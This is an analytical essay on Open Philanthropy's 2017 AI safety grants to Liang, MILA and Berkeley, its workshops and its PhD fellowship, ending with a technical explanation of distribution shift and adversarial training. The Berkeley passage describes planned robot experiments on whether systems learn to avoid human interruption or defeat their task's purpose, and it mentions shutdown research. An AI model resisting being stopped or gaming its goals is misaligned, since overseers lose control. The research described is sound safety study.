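A sceptic could say that the grants changed only what professors called their research. Machine learning researchers are used to describing the same project differently to different funders, and a professor who already studied how systems learn from human behaviour could call that work "AI safety". The field would then look larger and more respectable even though nobody was doing new research.

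Dewey provided some evidence on this in 2017, after the foundation had held a workshop for grantees and potential grantees. He said they were exploring ideas closely related to their earlier fields, but from an angle closer to what he thought alignment might require. The foundation had turned to machine learning researchers because they already had relevant skills, so a complete break with their earlier work would have been surprising, and probably wasteful. But Dewey gave no examples of how the new angle changed their work, so a sceptic could still suspect that it changed little.

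Open Philanthropy could also respond to relabelling by not renewing a grant. It wrote that it would probably not renew Bengio's if half or more of the money went to directions it did not find promising. This protects against a professor who takes the money and continues the same work, provided that the foundation can recognize when this happens.

Relabelling is least likely with someone like Russell, whose proposed topics were about human values from the start. But because he was already committed to AI safety, funding him could not show that the field was beginning to accept it. That took grants to professors new to the subject, with whom relabelling is most likely. Since neither kind of grant avoided both problems, the foundation sensibly funded both kinds of professor.

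Counting papers about "AI safety" can also understate how far worry about catastrophe had spread. A researcher who has that worry may describe a project in terms of self-driving cars or medical software, because colleagues find those respectable.

### The echo chamber

The "echo chamber" that Karnofsky worried about consisted of the foundation's closest technical advisers and the effective altruism community. The advisers he had spoken to most were friends of his and early in their careers, and he acknowledged that they did not represent researchers in general.

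Karnofsky replied in the essay on hits-based giving that Open Philanthropy published in April 2016. He wrote that staff would disclose relevant relationships to the people approving a grant, look hard for the best counterarguments, ask how their friendships might be distorting their judgement, and consult colleagues who had no such ties. Key staff would also try to understand the most important issues themselves. The foundation would still sometimes make grants that its friends strongly supported and few others found interesting, because refusing them could mean losing the biggest successes. But Karnofsky added that it would be a bad sign if no experts agreed with the foundation.

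The safeguards are reasonable, but they depend on people inside the circle noticing their own bias. Outsiders also became less able to check, because in August 2017 the foundation stopped writing publicly about its staff's personal relationships with the organisations it worked with.

Funding established academics could have been a stronger safeguard than any of these. Professors have reputations and salaries that do not depend on one foundation, so they are freer to disagree with it. Berger and Oehlsen wrote that many early grantees disagreed about what the risks were and how to reduce them, and that the foundation saw this as a strength of its approach.

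But Open Philanthropy also looked for professors who agreed with it. One reason it gave for funding Bengio was that his perspective on AI safety overlapped significantly with its own. When it forecast whether the Berkeley center would have a reasonably good reputation in the field after two years, it left its own technical advisers to judge the outcome.

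## How the faculty grants worked: close contact and open research agendas

Open Philanthropy wanted professors who were independent enough to disagree with it but who would work on problems it thought important. It tried to get both with three grants in 2017, totaling about $5.2 million: one to Percy Liang at Stanford, one to Yoshua Bengio, Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup in Montreal, and one to Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan at Berkeley. In *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018*, Karnofsky put the year's total for AI risk at about $40 million, so these professors received about 13% of it, far less than OpenAI.

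Dewey called such awards "relationship-based grants". He explained that the foundation's interests and the research problems it considered most important were a little unusual and hard to communicate, so staff had to spend time talking to professors and students to work out which projects would be most effective.

The obvious alternative was an open call for proposals, like the one the Future of Life Institute ran in 2015. By April 2017, when Open Philanthropy reviewed that round, it had become somewhat more worried about proposals that were nominally about AI safety but continued work the researchers would have done anyway. Applicants to an open call can easily make such work sound relevant by borrowing the call's vocabulary. In a long conversation, staff can ask what a researcher would do differently with the money.

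But conversations use up scarce staff time. Howie Lempel, Open Philanthropy's main contact for the 2015 round, thought the benefits of taking part justified the funding. He was less confident that they justified the substantial time he had spent.

### Percy Liang's grant from start to finish

In March 2017 the foundation recommended a $25,000 planning grant for Liang, an assistant professor of computer science. According to Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Percy Liang Planning Grant*, the money was to let him spend significant time helping the foundation decide whether to give his group a much larger grant. Dewey was also making planning grants to other professors so that he could talk with them at length about where their interests overlapped with the foundation's.

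A planning grant is a cheap way to find out whether a collaboration will work. Liang's was less than 2% of what he eventually received, and the foundation could still have declined to fund him further. But after weeks of discussion, both sides may find it awkward to back out.

The foundation asked Liang to describe the problems he planned to work on, why they mattered and how he might make progress. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang* lists four topics, of which he initially planned to pursue some:

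- Robustness against adversarial attacks, in which someone deliberately alters an input to make a system fail.
- Verification of the implementation of machine learning systems, which means checking that the software does what its design specifies.
- "Knowing what you don't know", or building systems that recognise how uncertain they are.
- "Natural language" supervision, in which people specify a system's rewards and goals through dialogue, in English or an engineered language.

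Liang illustrated the third topic in an interview with Marquart (2018), in *Transparent and Interpretable AI*. Researchers usually measure success by average accuracy, but he asked how anyone is supposed to use a system that is 80% reliable. If a patient asks how many painkillers to take, "I don't know" is a better answer than a dangerous guess.

Liang thought researchers could make experimentally verifiable progress on these topics, and that the general principles were reasonably likely to help with catastrophic risks from advanced AI. The foundation acknowledged that it would be much harder to evaluate whether the principles would help with those risks. Liang also expected the work to clarify how existing research on reliable machine learning related to the risks, which could bring more and better researchers to the subject. That benefit could occur even if his own results did not apply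 to transformative AI, so it fits the field-building argument especially well.

Two of the foundation's technical advisers reviewed the proposal. Both felt largely positive and told Dewey they recommended the grant, although they disagreed with Liang, and with each other, about the value of some parts of the proposal. In May the foundation recommended $1,337,600 over four years. Liang planned to spend about 20% of his research time on the agenda, and the money would also support about three graduate students.

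Liang's grant averaged about $334,000 a year, far more than grants in the 2015 round. Many projects in that round received an average of about $60,000 a year, less than the foundation would expect one graduate student to cost. Grantees from that round had also told the foundation that a series of one-year awards made it hard to plan work and hiring. All three of the 2017 faculty grants were for four years.

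### Why the foundation left the topics open

Open Philanthropy disagreed with Liang about which problems and approaches were most important, and it said so on a page that Stanford staff reviewed before publication. It decided that keeping his options relatively open would be more valuable than making him settle on an agreed agenda first.

The disagreements depended largely on intuitions about which research directions would turn out well, and the foundation could easily imagine coming round to Liang's view. Dewey had earlier doubted one line of research, but Liang persuaded him that it was likely to be useful. The foundation hoped to resolve the remaining disagreements over time by getting Liang, its advisers, its other grantees and other AI research organisations to discuss them.

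An example with invented numbers shows when a funder does better by letting a professor choose the research topic. Suppose one of two topics, A and B, will turn out to be worth 10 and the other 2, and the funder thinks there is a 60% chance that A is the better one. If the funder insists on A, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8. If the professor chooses after a year of work and discussion, and has an 80% chance of choosing correctly, the expected value is 8.4. If the professor instead continues with a favourite topic that has a 40% chance of being the better one, the expected value is 5.2.

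In this example, an open agenda is therefore worthwhile only if the professor's later choice is more reliable than the funder's current guess. That is plausible if the professor is learning from new results, but less so if the professor prefers some topics because they are easier to publish or more attractive to students, reasons that have little to do with reducing catastrophic risk.

The foundation's judgement of the person mattered so much because, without trust in the researcher's aims, a grant with an open agenda would be no different from an unrestricted grant. The foundation was "highly confident" that Liang understood and shared its interests and values. A funder with that trust can treat a disagreement about topics as a sign that either the funder or the researcher may have something to learn.

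### Check-ins and renewal

The foundation planned to speak to Liang in depth about every six months, with shorter, informal conversations about once a month if both sides had time. It wanted to know how the research was going and whether his team's view of its problems or its priorities had changed. It also planned to ask how else it could help.

At the end of the grant, Open Philanthropy would decide whether to renew it based on its advisers' evaluation of the work, Liang's proposed next steps and how well his programme had brought students into the field. These terms did not require Liang to keep to the four topics he had listed. Open Philanthropy was optimistic about renewing, and thought the most likely reason not to was that Liang might decide alignment research did not suit him or his students. It later recommended another $1.5 million for his research.

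The six-monthly conversations matched the foundation's general practice, which *An Update to How We're Thinking About Grant Check-Ins* (Davis 2018) described as informal phone calls at about that interval. Many funders require detailed reports to prove that grantees spent the money exactly as intended. Open Philanthropy had at first assumed that such reports might be useful, but it found little value in them because a hits-based grant can fail even if the grantee does everything it promised.

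Davis distinguished an "update", meaning news that changes how much staff expect from a grant, from "impact", meaning a major milestone that has probably made the world better. A new paper counted only as an update. This suits an open agenda, because staff cannot hold a professor to a plan the professor was free to change. Davis also found that field-building grants rarely produced a clear success or failure, and reported that the foundation would publish less follow-up on individual grants than it had first intended. Outsiders were therefore unlikely to learn whether the conversations with Liang resolved anything.

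### A famous laboratory that did not need much money

The Montreal grant was larger, and the foundation justified it more by the people than by the research plan. In July 2017 it recommended $2.4 million over four years to the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms (MILA), one of the leading university groups in deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers). Bengio and his co-investigators at the Université de Montréal would get $1.6 million, and Pineau and Precup, of McGill University, $800,000.

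Bengio had presented several directions for safety research. The technical advisers thought some of them quite likely to be valuable and had reservations about others. Open Philanthropy's *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms — AI Safety Research* (2017) explains that the foundation was not especially worried by this, because it considered disagreement normal in such a new field. The foundation let Bengio use the grant for whichever safety projects later looked most promising. It particularly wanted his students to be free to explore their own ideas and to ask its advisers and other grantees which work would be most effective.

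The foundation expected the grant to be worthwhile even if Bengio did exactly what he had proposed, including the parts its advisers doubted. This was mainly because it understood that many of the best machine learning researchers spent time in his laboratory before moving to other universities or to companies. If a few of them became interested in safety there, they might take that interest with them. Their ability also made the foundation more confident that the research would be good.

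MILA was already fairly well funded, and the foundation thought MILA could make only limited use of more money. Bengio said he could productively use another $400,000 a year for AI safety research, and Pineau and Precup said they could use $200,000 a year. The foundation gave them the full amounts.

The foundation planned fewer conversations with Bengio than with Liang, even though Bengio's grant was larger and the foundation wanted to reach a better understanding with him before it decided on renewal in 2020. Staff would visit Montreal for several days in the first few months, then speak to Bengio after six months and once a year after that.

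If the research was going well and that understanding had improved, Open Philanthropy would probably renew the grant. It would probably not renew if half or more of the money went to directions it found unpromising. This limit is loose, since Bengio could spend almost $800,000 of his $1.6 million on such work without reaching it. The foundation could reasonably accept that if it doubted its ability to pick topics or cared more about the students than about the papers.

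### Robots with badly chosen goals

The October 2017 grant to Levine and Dragan began with a narrower plan. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research* describes two gifts totalling $1,450,016 for four years of work by the two professors and four graduate students. Each professor would spend about 20% of their time on the work. The group would start with objective misspecification, which means giving a system a goal that fails to capture what people want, but they too could change their focus during the grant.

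In their proposal to the foundation, *An Empirical Exploration of AI Safety*, Levine and Dragan argued that a more complex environment gives a system many more ways to abuse a simple goal, perhaps exponentially more. Researchers might therefore miss most of the problem unless they ran experiments in sufficiently complex settings. Levine and Dragan proposed to use real robots that kept learning from experience.

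Some experiments would deliberately give a robot an easy way to defeat the purpose of its task. For instance, they might ask a mobile robot to deliver a container of liquid when emptying the container first would make the trip easier but pointless. They would also have people stop a robot or guide it by hand, and observe whether it developed ways to avoid the interference and how long that took. A robot that did so would be a laboratory-scale version of the accident Karnofsky feared.

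The proposal helps show whether professors were doing new work or only relabeling what they already did. Levine's laboratory already built robots that learned to grasp and push objects, and the project would build on that work. One robot had come to choose rubber erasers overwhelmingly because it learned early how to pick them up. The proposal added a plan to study such failures systematically, provoke them deliberately and test remedies. Dragan had already worked on safety, writing papers with Russell on whether a robot would let a person switch it off.

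A sceptic could still object that some of the money would pay for making robots more capable, since the professors expected to give them substantially more complex abilities in the first year. The experiments required capable robots, but the same robots would have been useful to a laboratory with no interest in safety.

### What the foundation gave up

Open Philanthropy left the topics open, so it could not insist on the research it thought most valuable. This also made the grants harder to evaluate. A professor might drop a topic because new evidence made that sensible, or just to return to old interests, and the foundation had to rely on its advisers to tell the difference.

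In return it hoped to attract people who would not have accepted instructions, and to learn from them. Research on other scientists suggests that the first hope was realistic. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) used data from the US National Institutes of Health, which fund medical research, to estimate how scientists respond to money for particular topics. It found that persuading a scientist to change direction even slightly took substantial funding. Scientists responded much more to funding calls close to their existing work, according to the American Economic Association's summary, *Nudging science in new directions*.

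If machine learning professors are similar to the scientists Myers studied, a fixed agenda would have cost more or attracted fewer of them. But the same finding suggests a drawback of open agendas, because professors who are free to choose will probably stay close to their existing research. Myers also estimated that targeted research might more than repay its extra cost, because the scientists who pursued those grants were more productive.

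### Money that replaces other money

A grant achieves less than it appears to if the professor would have done the same work with someone else's money. Suppose Liang would have supported two of his three students on the same topics without Open Philanthropy. The foundation would then be paying about $334,000 a year for one additional student on those topics, and the money that would have supported the other two could go to anything. This example is hypothetical, but Liang did have earlier support for similar research.

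The Future of Life Institute's *Predictable AI via Failure Detection and Robustness* describes a project by Percy Liang with a recommended budget of $255,160. Liang proposed to build systems that would keep working when conditions changed and detect when their assumptions had failed. Kumar listed the project in *AI Researcher Percy Liang* (2016), six months before the planning grant. The project overlaps with two of the topics Liang later gave Open Philanthropy, robustness and knowing what you don't know, but has no clear counterpart to verification or natural-language supervision.

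Liang had already received a smaller grant for safety work in the 2015 round, which Open Philanthropy helped fund. The 2017 grant may have changed the scale of his work more than its direction, since each year of it was worth more than the entire earlier grant. If Open Philanthropy's earlier contribution helped interest him in safety, continuing to fund his work was not a waste.

The risk was greater in Montreal. A rich laboratory can easily move its other funds around, so $400,000 a year labelled for safety may not add $400,000 of safety research. But a laboratory that does not need the money can also easily refuse it, which makes Bengio's acceptance slightly better evidence of real interest. The foundation also gave him no more than he said he could use for safety research, but this limited the potential waste only if his estimate referred to work he would not have done otherwise.

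### Who persuades whom

The foundation wanted its conversations to change minds on both sides. They would go wrong if its money did the persuading.

A professor who hopes to have a grant renewed has a reason to find out which research directions the advisers like and move towards them. Bengio's terms made this possible, since he knew that his use of half the money would matter for renewal, and his students were encouraged to talk to the advisers. The advisers' opinions could then shape his agenda even though it was formally open, and the foundation would lose the independent judgement it was paying for. Bengio had plenty of other funding and could ignore the pressure. The pressure would be stronger for an assistant professor like Liang, since assistant professors in America usually do not have tenure.

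An expert grantee may also persuade a programme officer that the grantee's favourite topic is exactly what the funder needs. This may have happened with Liang and Dewey, or the system may have worked, with Dewey hearing a good argument and correcting a mistake. Outsiders cannot tell which, because the foundation did not say what the line of research was or what changed Dewey's mind. It would be reassuring to know of cases in which a programme officer persuaded a professor to give up a favourite topic.

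Review by the technical advisers was the main protection, but advisers could have ties to the grantees. Jacob Steinhardt, an adviser to the foundation, was at Stanford with Liang. In January 2018 Steinhardt, Liang and a third Stanford researcher, Raghunathan, published *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, a paper on proving limits to the damage an attacker could do to a simple neural network. The foundation did not name the two advisers who reviewed Liang's proposal, and Steinhardt may not have been one of them. But in such a small field, a professor's collaborators were likely to be among the people best qualified to judge the professor's work.

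### One day a week

Dewey thought the world would be better off if people had spent years thinking about the risks full-time. The professors at Stanford and Berkeley planned to spend about a fifth of their time on the funded work. That is a lot for a busy academic with other projects, but it leaves most of the week for research unrelated to catastrophic risks.

Bengio's account of his thinking during the years of his grant suggests that money and occasional conversations did little to change his priorities. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he recalled that before 2023 he expected human-level AI to take decades to centuries and thought existential risks would become relevant only in the distant future. He was glad that some people studied AI safety but was "quite content" to continue his own work on giving neural networks the ability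 to reason.

Bengio credited a draft of Russell's 2019 book with making him more aware of the danger, but it did not change his course. He changed course because ChatGPT and GPT-4 were so much better than he had expected. He did not mention the foundation's grant. Goldman (2026) reported in *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix* that by January 2026 he was working on a technical solution to AI's biggest risks.

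People often simplify the story of how they changed their minds, and Bengio was not trying to evaluate a grant. The foundation can also claim a small, indirect part in his change, since it was funding Russell's center when the book came out. Still, while the foundation saw in 2017 that Bengio's views overlapped with its own, he evidently did not share its sense of how urgent the problem was, which was a large part of why it acted.

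The Montreal grant could have succeeded without converting Bengio, because he did not have to do the research himself. The same was true of Liang at Stanford. A fifth of his research time over four years comes to 0.8 years of full-time work, while three full-time graduate students would contribute 12 years over the same period. Any effect the foundation had on the research would have to come mostly through the students.

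## Training students: professors, workshops and PhD fellowships

Dewey described starting a research field as a "funding puzzle" full of "chickens and eggs". A field needs professors to supervise students, students who want to work on its problems, and workshops to discuss which questions are most important. Each is hard to get without the others. A student who wants to study AI safety needs a supervisor who will accept the topic, but a professor has little reason to learn a new subject if no students ask about it. Professors and students also organise the workshops, so nobody will hold one until some of them are interested in the subject.

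A funder can break the circle by paying for all of these at once. Until mid-2017 Open Philanthropy supported students mainly through their professors' grants, which supplied a supervisor and several students together. It still made such grants later, giving Russell's center at Berkeley another $200,000 over two years in November 2019 for research by graduate students and recent PhDs, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)*. But these grants don't help students whose universities have no interested professor, and the professor has a large say in what the students work on.

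### Workshops

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, not in journals, and the big conferences host smaller workshops on particular subjects. Dewey therefore thought paying for workshops was a good way to build a community.

As an experiment, the foundation held its own workshop for grantees and potential grantees, and asked the academics to give talks about the alignment problem. Dewey was pleased with how quickly they took to the subject, but they had or wanted the foundation's money, so their response is poor evidence of how other researchers would react.

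Steinhardt, the Stanford student who advised the foundation, organised the first "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild" workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in New York in June 2016. It was open to anyone who submitted a paper. His co-organisers included Liang, Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University and two researchers from MIRI, so the committee brought together two groups that otherwise had little to do with each other. The Future of Life Institute's 2015 grant round, to which the foundation had contributed, helped fund the workshop. In its 2017 review of that round, Open Philanthropy judged that the workshop had helped build the field, and disclosed that Steinhardt was its adviser.

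In the call for papers, Steinhardt (2016) asked how anyone can be confident that a system that worked well in the past will keep working when its inputs are new or hostile. The workshop had three themes: robustness, adaptation to large changes in a system's environment, and tools that let people monitor a large system and intervene when it goes wrong. Open Philanthropy sponsored the next workshop directly, at the NIPS conference in Barcelona that December. Steinhardt's second call for papers (2016) added the themes of awareness, meaning a system's ability to recognise when its predictions are no longer reliable, and value learning, or how a system could learn what its users care about.

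Both calls for papers used self-driving cars and automated surgical assistants as examples. A researcher could submit a paper without having any opinion about transformative AI, which probably made the workshops better at attracting newcomers but also makes their success harder to judge. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, a co-sponsor, counted 29 papers at the Barcelona workshop, but some were probably about work that researchers would have done anyway. CSER's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* also described the workshops as a way to embed safety in the wider field and give researchers somewhere to publish. Having somewhere to publish does help students who need publications.

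Workshops were cheap to support. In 2020 Open Philanthropy gave $3,500 for best-paper awards at an online workshop on trustworthy machine learning, and it later gave the same conference $3,000 for a workshop on security and safety, according to Good Ventures. At that price, a workshop is a good use of money if it influences even one or two students.

### What the fellowship offered

Dewey said in 2017 that the foundation hoped to offer a PhD fellowship that autumn. He expected much of the best research to come from students who had started thinking about the problems early in their careers and had time to explore many approaches. The foundation had never run a fellowship, and he called the plan experimental. It announced the first fellows in May 2018.

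The foundation paid each fellow's tuition and fees, plus a $40,000 stipend and $10,000 for research expenses every year. According to UCSB GradPost's *The Open Phil AI Fellowship Now Accepting Applications* (2020), the support lasted from the year of selection to the end of the fifth year of the PhD. Students in any country could apply, whatever their research topic within AI. Rutgers GradFund's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* lists the same payments and a previous deadline in October 2019, which was for the 2020 class.

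Open Philanthropy looked for fellows with strong academic records, technical knowledge and careful reasoning who wanted to centre their work on AI's lasting, large-scale effects. Its *Open Phil AI Fellowship* page for the 2018 class gives them a "broad mandate" to work out which research is most valuable, and then to do whatever they think will most improve the outcome of progress in AI. The foundation also planned to bring the fellows together once or twice a year to build a community with a culture of trust and debate.

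The fellowships left research agendas even more open than the grants to professors did. Liang had to describe his research problems and discuss them with the foundation before he got his main grant, while a fellow could in principle work on anything. The foundation still made its preferences known, which gave applicants a reason to take them into account. In a description of the fellowship from 2021 or later, Open Philanthropy listed example topics centred on AI alignment, sorted most of them into reward learning, reliability and interpretability (understanding how a trained model works inside), and said it expected fellows to find promising directions that were not on the list.

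### The classes of 2018 to 2020

The foundation chose 25 fellows in three years. The selection rates below are slight overestimates, because it gave only minimum numbers of applicants.

| Class | Fellows | Applicants | Selection rate | Total award | Average per fellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | More than 180 | 3.9% | $1,135,000 | $162,000 |
| 2019 | 8 | More than 175 | 4.6% | $2,325,000 | $291,000 |
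| 2020 | 10 | More than 380 | 2.6% | $2,300,000 | $230,000 |
| All three | 25 | More than 735 | 3.4% | $5,760,000 | $230,000 |

The 2018 figure is the original award given in Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship*. The foundation later raised the award to $1,245,000, or about $178,000 per fellow. All the totals are estimates because tuition and exchange rates could change. Together, the fellowships cost slightly more than the three faculty grants of 2017.

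The low average for 2018 suggests that many of that year's fellows were well into their degrees. At $50,000 a year before tuition, five years would cost $250,000, so if the terms were the same in 2018, the average award covered less than four years. Some fellows were already very accomplished. Noam Brown of Carnegie Mellon had helped create Libratus, the first AI system to beat top human players at no-limit poker. Chris Maddison of Oxford was a founding member of the AlphaGo project, which produced DeepMind's Go-playing system. Funding them did not fit Dewey's hope of reaching students early, though it could still affect what they did after graduating.

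Applications roughly doubled between 2019 and 2020. This is weak evidence of growing interest in AI risk, because a generous fellowship open to any topic in AI will attract students who mainly need funding. The number of places did not depend only on the number of applications. In 2021 Open Philanthropy chose only four fellows from 397 applicants, according to its page for that class.

### What the fellows worked on

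Many fellows worked on making systems dependable. Aditi Raghunathan, one of Liang's students, wanted to prove that systems would behave reliably even when someone was trying to fool them. Felix Berkenkamp, in Zurich, worked on robots that could learn safely in uncertain surroundings. According to Open Philanthropy's page on the 2019 class, Andrew Ilyas, Julius Adebayo and Lydia Liu all listed robust or reliable learning as an interest.

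Fewer studied what people want or how models work internally. Smitha Milli, whose advisers included Dragan, studied how a system can learn a person's preferences when the person behaves irrationally. Leqi Liu of Carnegie Mellon also worked on inferring preferences from behaviour. Ruth Fong at Oxford and Pratyusha Kalluri at Stanford worked on interpretability.

Other projects had no obvious connection to safety. Aidan Gomez at Oxford was trying to scale neural networks towards trillions of parameters, the numbers a network adjusts as it learns, although he was also interested in the risks of machine learning. Cody Coleman at Stanford wanted to reduce the cost of producing the best models, according to Open Philanthropy's 2020 page. If faster progress leaves less time to prepare for transformative AI, some of this research could have slightly worsened the problem the foundation was trying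 to solve. The foundation could reply that it was investing in the people more than in their dissertations, but the strength of that reply depends on how many of them eventually worked on the risks.

None of the 25 short descriptions mentions catastrophe or transformative AI. Only two, those of Milli and the Berkeley student Dan Hendrycks, refer to aligning systems with human values. The descriptions suggest that most fellows did not yet consider themselves AI safety researchers, though a short public biography can leave out a student's motives, and the foundation had selected for interest in AI's long-term effects.

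### Committed students or promising ones

The foundation's staff said the same thing in public. An anonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for members of that movement, had argued for scholarships for PhD students who already wanted to work on AI safety. Funders were supporting several select groups of early-career safety researchers. The writer thought that safety-minded PhD students around the world were not much weaker on average than the members of those groups, so if the groups were worth funding, a few of the students probably were too. The writer added that students who bring funding can bargain for a better supervisor and more freedom, and that interested students are one of the best ways to get a professor interested. On this view, a funder could break Dewey's circle by starting with committed students instead of professors.

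Catherine Olsson, who investigated the 2020 fellowships with Dewey, replied that the fellows were "mostly not early-career 'AI safety' researchers". She also said the writer needed much more evidence to claim that a large pool was, on average, nearly as strong as a select group within it. She was correcting particular points and did not try to give the foundation's full case. The writer answered that if the foundation did not expect fellows to work on safety, its reason for funding them must be quite different.

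The effect of a fellowship depends on what the student would have done without the money. An example with invented numbers compares two equally able students. A committed student has a 90% chance of working on AI risk with a fellowship and an 80% chance without one, because another funder would probably step in. A promising student with no particular commitment has a 20% chance with a fellowship and a 5% chance without one. The fellowship adds 10 percentage points for the committed student and 15 for the other, even though the other will probably work on something else. But if the committed student would otherwise have had only a 30% chance of continuing, the fellowship would add 60 points, and funding that student would clearly be the better choice. Olsson's point about quality matters because a much stronger researcher could be worth funding even with a smaller change in probability.

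The case for funding promising students is strongest if committed ones can easily find money elsewhere and a fellowship often changes what people work on. Strong machine learning students can usually get funding, which helps meet the first condition but also means that a fellowship may just replace a promising student's existing support. The foundation openly accepted this possibility. In *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, a message inviting applications, Bergal (2021) told students who already had funding that they were welcome if the programme's mission and community appealed to them.

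For those students, the foundation was mainly paying for membership in a community and independence from a supervisor's grants. More than $50,000 a year is a lot to pay for that. A student with outside funding still needs a supervisor who is willing to help with the topic, so the students may have had less freedom than the terms suggest.

Another participant in the forum discussion suspected that Open Philanthropy was mostly using the fellowship to buy prestige for AI safety. Four of the first 15 fellows had won best-paper awards at major conferences, which fits that suspicion, but a foundation looking only for the most capable researchers might well have chosen the same people.

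Besides funding a broader group of promising students as fellows, in 2018 Open Philanthropy gave about $159,000 over two years to two students it called "value-aligned and qualified early-career researchers". This was about an eighth of what it committed to that year's fellows.

The Future of Life Institute later made the opposite choice, limiting its Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship to students who plan to research AI existential safety, the prevention of AI catastrophes that could destroy humanity or its future. The payments are similar, with a stipend of up to $40,000 and a $10,000 research fund in the US, UK and Canada, according to Oregon State University's *AI Existential Safety PhD Fellowship 2026*. This condition makes the money less likely to fund unrelated work, but it excludes undecided students. The Future of Life Institute has not published a comparison with the more open approach,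 and it paused applications in autumn 2026 to reassess its fellowships.

### Did the fellowship change what students did?

Comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed selection would help show whether the fellowship led people to work on AI safety. If fellows were much more likely than these applicants to work on the risks five years later, the fellowship probably made a difference. Counting how many fellows now work on AI safety would not show this, because some would have done so anyway, especially once the subject became popular. The foundation could have made the comparison stronger by choosing at random among the last few candidates, though it would sometimes have rejected the one it preferred.

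Even then, 25 fellows are too few to detect a modest effect. If ten fellows and five of 25 runners-up went into safety research, the fellowship would seem to have doubled the rate, but chance could easily produce a gap of that size. The foundation would also have needed to compare people's plans when they applied with what they later worked on, and to ask whether fellows had interested their supervisors or other students in safety.

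Little of this evidence is public. In his review of 2017, Karnofsky reported that the foundation had completed an internal review of its AI grants, but it did so before choosing any fellows. His next review, *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, does not mention the fellowship. It describes a plan to build a team that could assess the foundation's impact more independently, and to understand the results in at least one or two areas much better by 2020.

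The fellows' supervisors are some indirect evidence that the circle was starting to break. Steinhardt was a student when he organised the 2016 workshops, and by 2020 he was advising two of that year's fellows, Hendrycks and Frances Ding, at Berkeley. Maddison, a 2018 fellow, was co-supervising another 2020 fellow, Dami Choi, in Toronto. Students had become supervisors within a few years, as the foundation hoped. But Steinhardt was committed to the subject before the foundation funded his workshops, and Maddison was probably heading for a research career anyway. Choi's project was to make neural network training faster, more reliable and easier to interpret, which many machine learning researchers with no interest in catastrophic risk would also want.

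## Why reliability research counted as work on catastrophic risk

Reliability matters to makers of medical software and self-driving cars, but Open Philanthropy also connected it to catastrophic risk, because a system can do very well in training and then behave quite differently in use. Such a difference could be disastrous in the future Dewey imagined, where people exert most of their influence over the world through AI systems.

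Open Philanthropy's *AI Fellowship*, a description of its PhD fellowship, gives the fullest surviving definition of reliability research, which is the search for ways to make AI systems "perform as desired" on inputs outside their training distribution or generated adversarially. The description dates from 2021 or later, since it names Anthropic and the Alignment Research Center, both founded in 2021, so its wording is poor evidence of what the foundation told professors in 2017. But parts of the text are probably older, because it places the foundation's technical advisers at OpenAI, Google Brain and Stanford, while elsewhere it mentions Steinhardt's laboratory at Berkeley.

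The idea goes back at least to 2017. In his talk that year, Dewey named reward learning and reliability as priorities for technical research. Reward learning research tries to have systems learn what people want instead of pursuing a goal written in advance. Reliability research, as he described it, dealt with systems that train in "really limited subsets" of the situations they will eventually face.

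### What ordinary training leaves out

In the simplest kind of machine learning, researchers start with many examples, each an input x with its correct answer y. The input might be a photograph and the answer "cat". The model has adjustable numbers called parameters, written θ, and a loss L measures how bad its answer is. Training looks for the parameters that give the lowest average loss:

minimise over θ: E[L(θ, x, y)]

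E stands for the average over the training distribution, the mix of situations the examples come from. Rare situations have little effect on this average, and situations missing from the mix have none.

Suppose a model misreads 1% of road signs by day and 40% at night, and 1% of its training pictures show night scenes. Its average error on that mixture is 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 40%, or about 1.4%. If half of its driving is at night, the error rises to 20.5%. Testing the model on more pictures from the same collection would not reveal the problem, because they would contain the same mixture.

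Researchers call such a change distribution shift. In the *Concrete Problems* paper that Karnofsky recommended, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) wanted a system trained on one distribution and used on another to perform well often and to detect when it was performing badly. Some of them had seen speech recognition systems trained on clean recordings do very poorly on noisy speech, while often being highly confident in their wrong transcriptions.

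One remedy is to weight each training example by its probability in use divided by its probability in training. In the road sign example, each night picture would count 0.5/0.01 = 50 times and each day picture about half a time. This works badly if the collection has only a few night pictures, because those few then have a large effect on the result, and it cannot work if there are none. It also assumes that the right answer for a given input stays the same in the new setting. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that nobody can test this assumption, so a system that relies on it may fail without warning.

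### Inputs chosen by an attacker

Distribution shift can happen by accident. An attacker deliberately looks for the inputs on which a model does worst. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the attacker into the training objective:

minimise over θ: E[max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)]

Here δ is a change to the input, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make. S is commonly the set of changes that alter each number in the input by at most a small amount ε. The attacker picks the allowed change that causes the greatest loss, and the designer looks for parameters that keep the average of these worst-case losses low. If the loss is small for every allowed change to an input, no allowed attack on that input will succeed.

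Finding the worst change exactly is usually too hard, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it. They calculated whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss, moved the value a small step in that direction, pulled it back if it had passed the limit, and repeated the process. They then trained the network on the altered images. Their best network for handwritten digits still got more than 89% right against the strongest attacks they tried, but their network for small colour photographs got only 46%.

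A linear classifier shows how tiny changes can do so much damage. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and chooses one class if the total is positive and the other if it is negative. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 inputs, and we can put these on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose every weight is either 0.02 or −0.02, and ε is 8/255, or eight steps on a brightness scale of 255.

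The attacker raises the inputs that have positive weights and lowers those that have negative ones, so that every change pushes the score the same way. The score moves by

3,072 × 0.02 × 8/255 ≈ 1.93

If a coin toss decides the direction of each change instead, most of the changes cancel out. The typical movement (the root mean square) grows only with the square root of the number of inputs:

√3,072 × 0.02 × 8/255 ≈ 0.035

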